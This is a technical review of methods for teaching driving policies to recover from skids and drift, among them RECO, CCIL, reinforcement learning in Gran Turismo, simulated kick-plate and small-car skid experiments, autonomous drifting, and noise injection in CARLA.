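*Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations* (Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, 2021) introduces RECO, which reuses parts of other recorded trips. In its example, a taxi drives on a grid of 25 squares, and the state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the destination. The taxi may end up on a square that no recorded trip with the current passenger and destination crossed, though a trip for a different passenger may have. RECO temporarily ignores the passenger and destination, pools all the recorded moves between squares, and plans a route back to a state that the demonstrations for the current trip cover, where ordinary imitation resumes.

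To plan the route, RECO sets up a small reinforcement learning problem with a reward of 1 for reaching a demonstrated state and a discount of 5 per cent per step. A return in three steps is worth 0.86 and one in ten steps 0.60, so the planner chooses the shortest way back. If no recorded moves lead back, the taxi requests help from a person. With plain imitation, the taxi still requested help in about 60 per cent of test trips after 150 recorded trips, while with the best version of RECO it hardly ever did after about 80 recorded trips.

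In a second test, which used continuous positions, an agent had to get around walls to reach one of four goals. RECO did better than imitation once it had enough recordings, but the advantage disappeared when the demonstrations started from all over the map. Ponnambalam and colleagues mention a self-driving car that roadworks force off its route, but they did not test RECO on driving.

The idea could still be useful for skids. If one recording includes a slide in the third corner, a planner that ignored the car's position on the track could use that slide in the seventh. This works only if the ignored information does not change the effect of an action, so the planner could ignore the scenery but not the friction of the road. If the recordings contained no slides, RECO would have no moves from slides to pool.

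CCIL makes new examples instead of reusing old ones. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, first train a network f on the demonstrations to predict how an action a changes the state s, so that the next state is s + f(s, a). They penalise the network if a small change in the state makes a large difference to its prediction. Then they work backwards. They take a state that the expert reached, change the expert's action by a small random amount Δ, and solve

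s′ + f(s′, a + Δ) = s_next

for s′, the state from which the changed action would lead to the expert's next state s_next. The pair of s′ and a + Δ becomes a new training example.

In a simple case, the state is the car's heading in degrees and the action is the number of degrees the car turns. The expert drives straight ahead, so the heading, the action and the next heading are all 0. If Δ is a turn of 1 degree to the right, the car must have started 1 degree to the left to end at 0. The new example teaches the policy to turn 1 degree right when the car points 1 degree left, which the expert never had to do.

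The network's predictions get less reliable farther from the recordings. Ke and colleagues prove that the error in a related version, which keeps the expert's action unchanged, is at most

ε + (K₁ + K₂) × distance

where ε is the network's error at the recorded state, and K₁ and K₂ measure how quickly the real and predicted motion can change as the state changes. On a simulated pendulum, whose true motion is known, the average error was 0.024, against a limit of 0.065. To keep errors small, the method discards any s′ too far from the recordings. A cut-off of 0.01, in the units of the state, worked for all 14 of their tasks.

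One of the tasks used to test CCIL was driving a small racing car, called F1tenth, in a simulator. The policies learned from a single demonstration to choose speed and steering based on distances from a laser scanner. Over 100 runs from random places on the track, the policy trained with CCIL succeeded more often and crashed less than a plain cloned policy. It also beat a policy trained on noisy copies of the recorded states and two methods that practise inside a learned model. The examples CCIL added all lay very close to the demonstration, so the test concerned small departures from the path.

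CCIL would have trouble extending its examples to a spin. A smooth network trained on data from gripping tyres is likely to predict that sideways force keeps rising past the tyres' peak, and CCIL would then produce examples with too little counter-steering or with steering in the wrong direction. The cut-off discards these bad examples, which protects the policy but leaves it with no generated examples of spins.

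Later methods change how the learner returns to familiar states or how firmly it stays near them. *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation* (2024) describes a way to generate whole paths from unfamiliar states to demonstrated ones. In *Stable-BC* (2024), a simulated car learns to cross an intersection while avoiding a human driver, both with and without CCIL's examples. It did well enough without them that they may be unnecessary. The policy in that test sets the car's velocity directly, so the simulation does not include tyre slip.

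### Reward in place of demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, a driving program practises recovering from its own mistakes. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a Gran Turismo racing program trained this way. According to Scimex's *A robot can race faster than the world's best in Gran Turismo*, GT Sophy won head-to-head races against four of the world's best players, with three combinations of car and track. The Decoder dates the contests to July and October 2021.

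GT Sophy did not need recordings of champion drivers. It trained in many different scenarios, with a reward that combined speed and racing etiquette. The conventional reward in Weaver and colleagues' comparison, which came from an earlier Gran Turismo project, shows how a simulated driver can learn recovery from a reward without examples. A spinning car makes no progress along the track, so an action that ends the spin sooner earns more. The penalty for leaving the track grows with the square of the speed, so a car that runs off at half the speed loses a quarter as much per step. The learner therefore gains by slowing down even when it can no longer stay on the track.

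A reward is useful only in situations that the learner reaches. Early in training, a policy loses control constantly, but usually in clumsy ways that a skilled driver would never face. Later it seldom slides. If a good policy spins once in 100 two-minute laps, it can practise recovery only once in more than three hours of driving. Varying the starting situations can produce these rare cases much more often. According to Weaver and colleagues, earlier successes in Gran Turismo depended on custom rewards, special training schedules and starting positions, and several days of practice on multiple machines. Their own reinforcement learning baseline had a simpler set-up and finished only 41.5 per cent of its laps after 8 million steps. One longer run, of 17 million steps, reached 95 per cent.

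GT Sophy kept control well enough to beat champions, but its wins do not show whether it recovers well from slides or rarely slides. The best racing drivers probably do both.

The original GT Sophy also relied on information that would be hard to get in a real car, such as the exact positions of all the cars. Later versions relied on it less. The program in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) drives alone on the track using images and measurements from the car. It outputs changes in the steering angle, whereas GT Sophy chose the angle itself. The paper defines superhuman driving as beating the best human lap time in each scenario, taken from a collection of more than 130,000 laps.

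*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extended this to races against other cars. The driving network uses only the car's own camera view and onboard sensors. A second network, the critic, estimates future reward and still receives the exact positions, only during training. The resulting driver consistently beat the game's built-in opponents.

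Lee and colleagues also gave the driving network a memory so that it could keep track of the road layout and of opponents that had left its view. Memory could help in a skid too, because a sequence of images shows how fast the car is rotating.

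## Experiments that begin with the car out of control

Driving schools teach skid control with a kick plate, a panel in the road that jerks sideways under the rear wheels to make the car slide. Seokjun Lee and Seung-Hyun Kong built a simulated version for *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* and trained a policy to recover from the slide and steer around obstacles ahead. Ilie and colleagues started a simulated car, and later a physical model car, from many different skids. In both experiments, the tyres have already lost grip when the policy takes over.

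### A kick and then an obstacle

Lee and Kong's simulated car, a rear-wheel-drive BMW, reaches the kick plate at 70 km/h on a three-lane road with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The simulator then twists the car left or right for 0.3 seconds with a moment of 8,000 to 10,000 newton-metres. Without tyre resistance, the car would end up rotating at about 46 to 58 degrees per second. The policy takes control when the kick ends.

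Up to two obstacles stand 30 to 70 metres ahead, or 1.5 to 3.6 seconds away, and at least one lane is always open. Even a car travelling straight would need about 48 metres to stop on this surface, so the policy often has to steer past the obstacles while the car is still sliding.

The policy receives eight measurements of the car's motion and position, including its sideslip angle and yaw rate, and 90 distances to the nearest obstacle or road edge, one for each degree of its forward view. It chooses a pedal position and how fast to turn the steering wheel 20 times a second. An earlier version chose the steering angle directly, and it learned to swing the wheel from one end of its range to the other in a single step, a speed of 18,000 degrees per second. Lee and Kong then capped the steering speed at 700 degrees per second.

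A run succeeds if the sideslip angle stays below 1 degree for 100 steps (five seconds) and the car has neither hit anything nor left the road. It fails immediately if the sideslip exceeds 37 degrees, the maximum steering angle of the front wheels. The success condition is a strict test of whether the slide has ended, but the 37-degree limit excludes deeper slides, including some that a driver might still recover from.

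### Learning from a driver who usually fails

A person using a racing wheel recorded 21 minutes of demonstrations by driving the simulated car through 200 kicks. The same driver then did 100 further test runs without knowing the direction of the kick or the position of the obstacles, and succeeded in about 15 per cent of them.

The driver has to time the counter-steering and pick an open lane at the same time, and in a simulator has to do both without feeling the car rotate. One person made all these attempts, and a professional drifter might do much better, but a developer who wants demonstrations of recovery from accidental skids should expect many of them to be bad.

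Lee and Kong trained five policies and tested each of them 500 times with random kicks and obstacles.

| Method | What it learns from | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recordings only | 0.4% |
| AMP | Reward, plus a bonus for resembling the recordings | 8.6% |
| SAC | Reward only | 19.0% |
| BC-SAC | Reward and recordings, in a fixed balance | 34.6% |
| QC-SAC | Reward, plus recorded actions that seem better than its own | 81.8% |

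The cloned policy succeeded in two runs out of 500, far fewer than the driver it copied. Every demonstration began with a skid, and the recordings totalled 21 minutes, compared with the 35 seconds of recovery that the earlier estimate gave for 80,000 hours of ordinary driving, so the policy did not lack examples of skids. But many of the recorded corrections failed, and cloning copies those as faithfully as the good ones. Compounding error must have played some part too. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, though a clone trained only on the successful runs would have helped.

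Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard reinforcement learning method. It trains a critic, Q(s, a), to estimate the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates. It also rewards some randomness, so the policy keeps trying new actions. In a slide, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, so a policy that begins with random actions rarely produces a successful run to learn from.

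Demonstrations could supply examples of successful recoveries, but the two older hybrid methods, BC-SAC and AMP, also pull the policy towards the driver's mistakes, even when it has found a better action that the reward favours. AMP did worse than SAC, which used no demonstrations.

QC-SAC compares the two actions before it copies anything. For a recorded state s in which the driver took action a_d and the policy would take action a, the weight on imitation is

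C = max(Q⁻(s, a_d) − Q(s, a), 0)

where Q⁻ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. Suppose the critic expects a future reward of 30 after the driver's action. If it expects 20 after the policy's own action, the weight is 10 and the policy moves towards the driver's. If it expects 35, the weight is zero and the recording has no direct influence on the policy in that state.

This works only if the critic is accurate, so Lee and Kong train it on the recordings as well as on the policy's own runs. Failed demonstrations are useful here because the critic can learn from them which actions ended badly. Performance dropped sharply when Lee and Kong left the recordings out of the critic's training. The software also adds the policy's own runs to the demonstrations whenever they earn more reward than the average demonstration. Without these additions, performance began to fall after about 2,000 runs,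 probably because the policy was overfitting to a small set of useful recordings.

### How far the 82 per cent holds

Lee and Kong judge that 87 of QC-SAC's 91 failures were unavoidable because obstacles blocked the sliding car's path. Excluding these raises the success rate to 99 per cent. That figure depends on their judgement of what was physically possible, for which they give no separate calculation.

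Friction affected the results more than any other condition tested. The policy was trained at a coefficient of 0.4, and its success rate fell to 37 per cent when it was tested at 0.32 without retraining. The paper's explanation is that the tyres could no longer supply enough sideways force even at full counter-steer. If so, no driver could have recovered from many of these slides, though no other controller was given the same test. A car with 20 per cent more resistance to rotation recovered in 69 per cent of runs, and more often overshot into a skid on the other side.

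The result also depends on how the designers weight distance from obstacles, progress along the road, and smooth, stable driving in the reward. Lee and Kong tried six other weightings, and all did worse, with success rates from 38 to 78 per cent. If the rival methods used the same reward, part of QC-SAC's lead could come from a weighting that happened to suit it. Even at 38 per cent, though, QC-SAC would be slightly ahead of the best rival.

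To test path following separately from path choice, Lee and Kong also took 100 runs in which QC-SAC had succeeded and gave the paths to two conventional steering controllers to follow from the same kick. One completed 71 of them and the other 47, so having a workable path was often not enough. The comparison was somewhat unfair because neither controller could use the pedals, but both also relied on a simplified tyre model that becomes inaccurate in a large slide.

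The experiments did not use a real car, but Lee and Kong connected the policy to a physical steering wheel and fed its measured angle back into the simulation. The success rate fell only slightly, to 78.2 per cent. This tests the delay in the steering but not the tyres or the road.

### Deciding when a car has recovered

Researchers have disagreed about what counts as a recovery. Ilie and colleagues mention a simulated study of rear-end collisions that counted a run as safe if the car came to a stop. They propose a definition based on the map of sideslip and yaw rate: a car has recovered when it is close enough to the stable point for straight driving and to its intended path. For their small car, this means satisfying all of these limits at once:

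| Quantity | Limit in either direction |
|---|---|
| Sideslip angle | 4° |
| Yaw rate | 10° per second |
| Steering angle | 10° |
| Heading error relative to the path | 5° |
| Distance from the path | 1.1 m |
| Rate of change of sideslip | 7 radians per second |
| Rate of change of yaw rate | 17.5 radians per second squared |

The car must also stay within 1.1 metres of the path throughout, so a run fails if the car slides out of the lane, even if it comes back.

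The car only needs to be inside these limits for one moment. Ilie and colleagues included the two rates of change to exclude a car that is only passing through on its way to another skid, but the limits on them are very loose. Tyre forces can change the sideslip at a rate of at most about μg/V, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 4 metres per second and a friction coefficient of 1, that is 2.5 radians per second. At that speed, a car that meets the limit on yaw rate therefore cannot come near the sideslip-rate limit of 7 radians per second, so the sideslip-rate limit excludes nothing.

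The other limits provide most of the protection against mistaking a second skid for a recovery. A car that swings from one side to the other usually rotates fastest as its nose passes the direction of travel, so it exceeds the yaw rate limit just when its sideslip is zero. Lee and Kong's five-second rule guards more safely against a second skid, but it does not require the car to return to its lane.

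### Racing before recovery

Ilie and colleagues suspected that a policy would learn recovery better if it had already learned to race. They first trained one by reinforcement learning on a simulated slippery track, with a reward for progress and a penalty for leaving the track. The policy learned to drift without explicit instruction because drifting was the fastest way through the corners, and so it practised starting, holding and ending slides. Training took 120 million steps, or 333 hours of simulated driving.

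They then moved the policy to a straight lane, where every run begins in a skid, and changed the reward to

- −0.01 for each step,
- +100 for reaching the recovered state,
- −50 for leaving the lane.

At 100 steps a second, the step penalty subtracts only one point per second. The training software's default discount of 1 per cent per step creates much more urgency, because it cuts a reward one second away to 37 per cent of its value.

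Ilie and colleagues carried over the policy network unchanged but reset the critic, because it had learned to predict racing rewards. They also made the policy's actions more random again, so that training would explore recoveries instead of repeating racing behavior. They then continued training for another 50 million steps.

They tested all the controllers on 294 starting states, which were every combination of seven sideslip angles (up to 80 degrees either way), seven yaw rates (up to 745 degrees per second either way), two speeds and three heading errors. They had widened the range until every controller failed on the most extreme skids.

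| Controller | Recovered, of 294 | Of the 38 the path tracker recovered | Of the other 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracker | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Model predictive control | 43 | 34 | 9 |
| Recovery training only | 94 | 36 | 58 |
| Racing training only | 95 | 36 | 59 |
| Racing, then recovery | 109 | 37 | 72 |

The path tracker is a weak baseline because it can only steer at constant speed. The model predictive controller plans ahead, but its tyre model ignores how throttle and braking reduce cornering grip. Ilie and colleagues do not claim to beat the best controllers designed for drifting. Comparing the three learned policies with each other is more informative than comparing them with these two baselines.

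The policy trained only on racing recovered as well as the one trained only on recovery, though it had never practised recovering on a straight road. It did especially well when the car's rotation was making the slide worse, which also happens when a racer pushes too hard in a corner. The recovery-only policy struggled most with those skids. On the states that the path tracker could also handle, the combined policy recovered in 0.35 seconds on average, compared with 0.79 for the path tracker.

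### Why a wider range of skids did not help

In recovery training, the car started with at most 20 degrees of sideslip and a yaw rate of at most 45 degrees per second. The smallest nonzero values in the test grid were about 27 degrees of sideslip and a yaw rate of 248 degrees per second, so only six of the 294 starting states were within the training range. Two of those six already met the definition of recovery.

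Starting the training runs from larger skids did not improve recovery, which suggests that missing practice was not the whole problem. Ilie and colleagues tried this in two ways, both without any racing. One policy trained on the wider range of skids from the beginning and recovered from 87 states. The other began with mild skids, moved on to harder ones as it improved, and recovered from 92. The original recovery-only policy, trained on a narrow range, recovered from 94.

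The narrow-range policy also recovered from at least 88 states outside its starting range. This is some evidence against the view that learned drivers fail in a spin only because they have never been in one. However, the policy may have visited some of those states while learning, since a learner that steers badly can turn a mild skid into a severe one.

The result has other possible explanations, which matter when applying it to imitation. Starting a reinforcement learner in a skid gives it a chance to find the right action, while a good demonstration shows it the action. The experiment varied only the starting states, so it leaves open whether a policy would gain from recordings of expert recoveries over the same range.

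Many of the added skids were probably impossible to recover from. Even the best policy failed from 185 of the 294 states, and nobody knows how many of these a perfect driver could have recovered from. A learner that starts in an unrecoverable skid leaves the lane whatever it does, so it learns little about steering. If a wider range includes more of these starts and training is no longer, the learner gets less useful practice.

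The combined policy may also have had more training in total. It trained for 170 million steps, 50 million of them on recovery. Ilie and colleagues do not state how long the recovery-only policies trained, but if that was also 50 million steps, the combined policy trained for more than three times as long.

Racing also provided better feedback. A racing agent receives a reward at every step in which it moves forward, so a slightly better slide brings more reward than a slightly worse one. In recovery training, the large rewards come only at the end. A racing agent also usually enters a slide through its own steering and throttle, at the edge of what it can control, while random starts may combine a sideslip and a yaw rate that seldom occur together.

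Finally, chance could account for some of the differences. Ilie and colleagues give only one count for each training method, so we can't tell how much the counts would vary if training were repeated. The gap between 87 and 94 is too small to prove that a wider range does harm, and even the lead of 109 over 94 would be more convincing with repeated runs.

A fairer test would give every policy 170 million steps and drop the starts from which the car cannot recover. Dallas and colleagues' method of simulating full counter-steer with no throttle could identify most of those starts in advance. Until someone runs this test, the ablation supports only the conclusion that adding random skids to training is not enough by itself, and that learning to control slides in another task can help.

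### Real skids on a small car

Ilie and colleagues also tested the combined policy on a real one-tenth-scale car. They fitted hard plastic covers to its tyres and drove it on a smooth epoxy floor so that it would slide at low speed. They measured how the car responded, adjusted the simulator to match, and retrained the policy from scratch, randomly varying the settings they were least sure of.

A replayed sequence of recorded steering and speed commands started each skid, and then the policy or the path tracker took over. Each controller had 30 attempts at each of three skids, though one recording was corrupted. The sideslip angles and yaw rates in the table are medians, without their signs.

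| Starting skid | Sideslip | Yaw rate | Path tracker recovered | Combined policy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6° | 45° per second | 21 of 30 (70%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Medium | 19° | 92° per second | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 28 of 29 (96.6%) |
| Hard | 28° | 120° per second | 0 of 30 (0%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

In the medium and hard skids, the rotation was making the slide worse, so the car was beginning to spin out. In the hard skid, the car also pointed 36 degrees away from its path. The gap between the controllers is too large to be due to chance, and it shows that a policy trained in simulation can recover from a real slide. But even the hard skid was mild compared with most of those in the simulated test, where yaw rates were up to six times as high.

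The small car gives a policy less time to react than a full-size car would, but this test allowed more room to recover relative to the car's size. With the same friction and similar tyres, a car ten times longer would behave the same way at about 3.2 times the speed, and everything would take 3.2 times as long. The hard skid would then correspond to a full-size car moving at about 36 km/h and rotating at 38 degrees per second, and the average recovery would take 3.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The lane in this experiment was 2.2 metres wide, which corresponds to 22 metres for the full-size car, or about six ordinary lanes. A recovery that stays within the limits of this test could therefore take a full-size car across oncoming traffic and off the road.

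Cameras around the room tracked the car's position 200 times a second, and the software used this to calculate its sideslip and yaw rate. A production car has no such tracking. It can measure yaw rate directly but has to estimate sideslip, which is difficult when the surface's friction is unknown. Lee and Kong's policy was also given its sideslip, in this case by the simulator. Neither policy had to recognise a skid from camera images. Ilie and colleagues tested only straight paths without obstacles.

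### Full-size cars that slide on purpose

Researchers have used learned policies to control full-size cars with sliding tyres, though for deliberate drifts. In *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning*, Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues (2024) trained a policy that drifted a Toyota GR Supra and a Lexus LC 500 around test tracks. It held sideslip angles of up to 63 degrees and passed its target points with errors as small as 10 centimetres.

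The team used recordings of ordinary driving and of attempted drifts to learn a simulator of the car, including how the tyre forces level off and how uncertain each prediction was. It then trained the policy in the simulator by reinforcement learning, rather than training it to copy the recordings of the car sliding. The policy drove the real cars without further training.

A failed drift is nearly as useful for this purpose as a good one, because the recording shows how the car responded to the steering and throttle even if the driver should have done something else. This largely removes the problem that ruined cloning in Lee and Kong's experiment. The amount of data can also be small, as in *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models* (2023).

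Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues based their reward on drifting competitions, in which judges want large angles, smooth driving and accuracy. They rewarded the energy that the rear tyres absorb rather than sideslip itself. This energy is roughly the friction force multiplied by the speed at which the tyre slides over the road. Rewarding sideslip directly could discourage switching between left-hand and right-hand drifts, because sideslip has to pass through zero during the switch. A safety system would need nearly the opposite reward, one for ending the slide, but it could be trained in the same simulator.

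The accuracy of such a simulator depends on how well it matches the tyres and the road, and Lee and Kong's result at lower friction shows how much a mismatch can matter. *One Model to Drift Them All* (Djeumou, Lew and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a diffusion model, the kind of network best known for generating images. Here it generates plausible settings for a physical model of the car. It learned from recordings without labels for the vehicle or conditions. During a drive, it uses the latest measurements to find settings that fit the present car, tyres and road, and a model predictive controller uses them to plan the steering and throttle.

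A single diffusion model drifted both the Supra and the Lexus, on different tyres and in varying road conditions. It matched models built for one set-up and outperformed them in conditions that were new to both. This could help with accidental skids, in which the friction has often just changed. But in a deliberate drift, the controller starts the slide itself and has already been measuring how the tyres behave, while on hitting ice it has perhaps a second to estimate the new friction.

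### Copying an expert at drifting

*At the Limit* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested imitation more directly, using an expert that could drift well. In a simulation of a tenth-scale car, a conventional controller drifted in circles and figures of eight for 200 runs each. Random disturbances to the car's motion added variety and corrections to the recordings. The researchers trained one policy to imitate these recordings and others by reinforcement learning, with and without the recordings as a starting point.

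A run counted as a success if the car drifted for two laps of each circle without straying too far from the planned path, heading or sideslip. In the disturbed runs, the car began up to 20 per cent away from the ideal drift, its properties differed from those in training by up to 20 per cent, and random forces acted on the tyres.

| Driver | Circle, undisturbed | Circle, disturbed | Figure of eight, undisturbed | Figure of eight, disturbed |
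|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert controller | 100% | 68% | 100% | 25% |
| Imitation | 100% | 17% | 96% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning, with or without recordings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A policy can therefore learn to hold an unstable slide from good demonstrations, which cloning did not achieve with Lee and Kong's failed ones. But the imitation policy tolerated disturbances much less well than its expert did, even though its training also favoured actions that a critic rated highly. Although the data included corrections, the policy evidently did not learn all of the expert's ability to recover a drift.

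The perfect scores for reinforcement learning call for some caution. He and colleagues took the figures for the two conditions from different points in training, so no single learned policy produced a whole row of results. Success also depended heavily on the algorithm. The team's new method did not need demonstrations, but ordinary SAC, given the same number of practice runs, never succeeded at either drift when it started from scratch. After first copying the expert, it learned the circle but not the figure of eight.

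## Simulated cities where the expert's steering is disturbed

He and colleagues disturbed the simulated car in their drifting experiment so that the expert's recordings would include corrections. Researchers have used this method, called noise injection, in simulated cities since at least 2017. The failures there are milder: the car wanders out of its lane or off the road with its tyres still gripping, or it brakes too late and hits something. Researchers didn't count skids in any of the city experiments.

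### Disturb the car and keep the correction

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, trained a network to drive through CARLA's towns from camera images and to obey commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". A person recorded two hours of driving with a steering wheel and pedals. Side cameras supplied off-centre views, as in NVIDIA's system, but the resulting policies were not robust enough. The team therefore added noise to about 12 of the 120 minutes:

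1. While the driver steers, the software adds an error that grows and then shrinks.
2. The car obeys the sum of the two and starts to drift.
3. The driver notices and steers back.
4. The software saves the camera images with the driver's own steering, leaving out the added error.

Suppose the software pushes the steering 0.10 to the right, on a scale where 1 is full lock, and the driver steers 0.25 to the left in response. The car steers 0.15 to the left, but the label is the driver's 0.25. If the software saved the sum as the label, the policy would learn from the start of every disturbance to veer off course for no reason.

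The labels are still imperfect. In the published example, the car drifts right for about a second before the driver reacts. During that second the driver steers as if nothing were wrong, so the policy learns to ignore the start of a drift. While the push lasts, the driver has to steer against it as well as back towards the lane, so the label is too large for a car that isn't being pushed. A computer expert that calculates its steering from the car's position reacts at once and largely avoids both problems. It also doesn't get tired, whereas the human driver found strong noise exhausting.

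### What twelve minutes of noise changed

Codevilla and colleagues compared this policy with one trained without the noisy recordings. In each simulated town, the car had to complete 50 trips between points at least a kilometre apart. They also trained policies for a one-fifth-scale truck and tested them on a residential route with 14 intersections. A person took over if the truck hit something, stayed off the road for more than five seconds or missed the same turn twice.

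| Measure | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed, training town | 88% | 56% |
| Trips completed, new town | 64% | 22% |
| Kilometres between infractions, training town | 2.34 | 1.31 |
| Kilometres between infractions, new town | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| Truck: takeovers per run | 0.67 | 8.67 |
| Truck: turns missed | 0% | 24.4% |
| Truck: minutes to finish | 2:19 | 4:39 |

These are large effects for 12 minutes of data, and they are in addition to whatever the side cameras contributed. Each policy seems to be a single trained network, so some of the difference could be luck in training. But the effect appeared in both the simulator and the truck, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it. The comparison doesn't show whether the policies recovered from drifts better or just drifted less, because Codevilla and colleagues counted completed trips and infractions and never started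 a car off course to see whether it came back.

### One pulse, worked through

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, replaced the human driver with a privileged expert, a program that reads the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians from the simulator. They gave the noise a precise form:

s(t) = σγ max(0, 1 − |2(t − t₀)/τ − 1|)

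where s(t) is the steering added at time t, t₀ the start of the pulse, τ its duration, γ its peak and σ its direction, either +1 or −1. They used noise during 20 per cent of data collection. Each second, a pulse started with a probability of 0.1. Its direction was random, its duration was anywhere from 0.5 to 2 seconds, and its peak was always 0.15. *CARLA* (2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, describes a pulse with the same duration and peak.

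A one-second pulse adds steering of 0.075 after a quarter of a second, 0.15 after half a second, 0.075 again after three quarters, and zero at the end. This example assumes that full lock turns the front wheels 35 degrees, which makes the peak about 5 degrees, and that the car has 2.8 metres between its axles. The expert drives at 35 km/h on straight roads. If the expert did not respond, the pulse would turn the car by about 9 degrees and leave it 0.8 metres off its line, moving sideways at 1.5 metres per second. A two-second pulse would put it about 3 metres off.

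In practice the expert corrects the steering throughout, so the recorded departures are smaller. The sideways acceleration peaks at about 0.3 g, so the tyres keep their grip on a dry road.

If the 20 per cent means that the noise was switched on for a fifth of the driving, ten hours of data contain about 720 pulses, lasting 15 minutes in total.

The 2019 study did not train a policy without noise, so its tests cannot show how much the steering pulses helped. They did reveal a failure that steering noise does not address. In an empty, unfamiliar town with new weather, policies trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91 per cent of trips, while those trained on 100 hours completed only 55 per cent. Most of the difference came from timeouts, which rose from 4 to 42 per cent of trips. In the recordings, a car stopped at a light is nearly always still stopped a moment later, so the policy learns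 to treat being stopped as a reason to stay stopped. This resembles the copycat problem. Adding a speed-prediction task to the training reduced the failure but did not eliminate it. Steering pulses never stop the car for no reason, so they add no examples of it moving off again.

### Matching the noise to the learner's mistakes

The pulse's peak of 0.15 was a fixed choice. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, calculate the noise from the learner's own errors instead. Their method alternates between recording and training:

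1. The expert gives some demonstrations with an initial amount of noise.
2. Engineers train a policy on them.
3. On demonstrations held out from training, they compare the policy's actions with the expert's.
4. They set the new noise to have the same pattern of errors, scaled up or down to the error they expect from the finished policy.
5. The expert gives more demonstrations with this noise, and engineers retrain on everything.

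The pattern in step 4 is a covariance matrix,

Σ = average of (â − a)(â − a)ᵀ

where â is the policy's action and a the expert's. For steering alone, this is just the mean squared error. If the policy's steering is off by 1, −1, 3 and −1 degrees at four moments, Σ is (1 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.7 degrees. If the engineers expect the finished policy's squared error to be three times as large, they use 9 instead, or a standard deviation of 3 degrees. With several controls, the matrix puts most of the noise where the policy errs most. A policy that steers badly but controls its speed well gets noisy steering and a nearly undisturbed throttle.

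The theory gives the matching only weak support. Laskey and colleagues prove that, over a drive of T steps, the learner's total error on its own drives differs from its error on the noisy recordings by at most T√(D/2), where D measures how differently the two sets of drives are distributed. Because they cap the error at 1 per step, the difference can never exceed T, so the bound is informative only when D is below 2. They also prove that any nonzero amount of Gaussian noise reduces D for any learner that makes mistakes, so the case for choosing the amount carefully rests on the experiments.

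None of those experiments involved driving. On four simulated walking and running robots, DART did about as well as DAgger, while plain cloning did worse on two of them. Adding the same amount of noise to every control, without adjusting it, worked poorly, which supports the matching. On the simulated humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection, the noisy expert earned 5 per cent less reward than usual, whereas the partly trained policies that DAgger put in control earned over 80 per cent less. With a real car, that difference could determine whether collecting the data is feasible.

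Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a real robot to push objects aside and reach a bottle in a cupboard. Cloning succeeded 49 per cent of the time, while DART succeeded 79 per cent of the time with the squared error scaled up by three. Scaling it up by six lowered this to 72 per cent, perhaps because the people struggled to demonstrate well against that much noise.

A drawback of DART's noise for cars is that it draws a new random error at every step, and these errors largely cancel out. Over ten steps, independent steering errors turn the car only about a third as far as a constant error of the same typical size. A learner that pulls to the right probably keeps pulling for a while, and DART matches the size of its errors but not how long they last. The triangular pulse matches the size of the learner's errors less closely, but it pushes the car steadily in one direction.

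### Which of the learner's states are worth adding

Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020) tried both DART's noise and the pulses in CARLA and got similar results (*Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-Based Urban Autonomous Driving*). DART put most of its noise into the steering, so it produced much the same drifts as the pulses.

Prakash and colleagues also tried DAgger, adding two hours of the learner's own driving in each round, but it gained little over noisy demonstrations alone. The states the learner reached closely resembled those in the ten hours of noisy expert driving. The policy had already learned to keep its lane, so most of its own driving was uneventful too. Its serious failures were hitting pedestrians, hitting cars and running red lights, and in most of them it had not braked enough.

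Their remedy was to keep only the critical states, meaning those where the learner disagrees most with the expert. With H(s) as the disagreement in state s, a state is critical if

H(s) > α × (largest H on the learner's drives)

for some α below 1. If the largest error is 0.8 and α is 0.5, only states with an error above 0.4 go into the data. Of the measures they tried for H, the error in braking alone gave the best results in new conditions. Choosing the states where the policy was least certain produced an over-cautious driver that often ran out of time. A replay buffer, which is a store of training examples, controlled how much old and new data each policy trained on.

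The table adds up their results in dense traffic over all the weather conditions they tested. A trip counts as a success if the car arrives in time without a collision.

| Test conditions | Noisy demonstrations only | With critical states added |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 46 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Training town, new weather | 96 of 250 | 136 of 250 |
| New town, familiar weather | 22 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
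| New town, new weather | 64 of 250 | 91 of 250 |

Prakash and colleagues report that their method reached 87 per cent of the expert's performance, with about a tenth of the collisions of earlier systems. But the expert itself does poorly on this test. The time limit assumes a constant 5 km/h along the shortest route, with no allowance for red lights or traffic jams, so a careful driver often runs out of time. An expert that ignored red lights had a higher success rate than one that obeyed them, even though it crashed more. In the new town, neither policy completed a single trip in two kinds of rain at sunset, where glare and reflections make the images hard to read, a problem that more examples of braking would not fix.

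The learner cannot undo a collision, so it needs examples from the moments before one, and critical states can supply them. The filter that selects these states might also pick out the second before a skid if it compared throttle and steering instead of braking, but Prakash and colleagues did not try this.

### When the expert knows too much

All these methods assume that the learner could, in principle, work out the expert's answer from its own inputs, but this is often false when the expert has privileged information.

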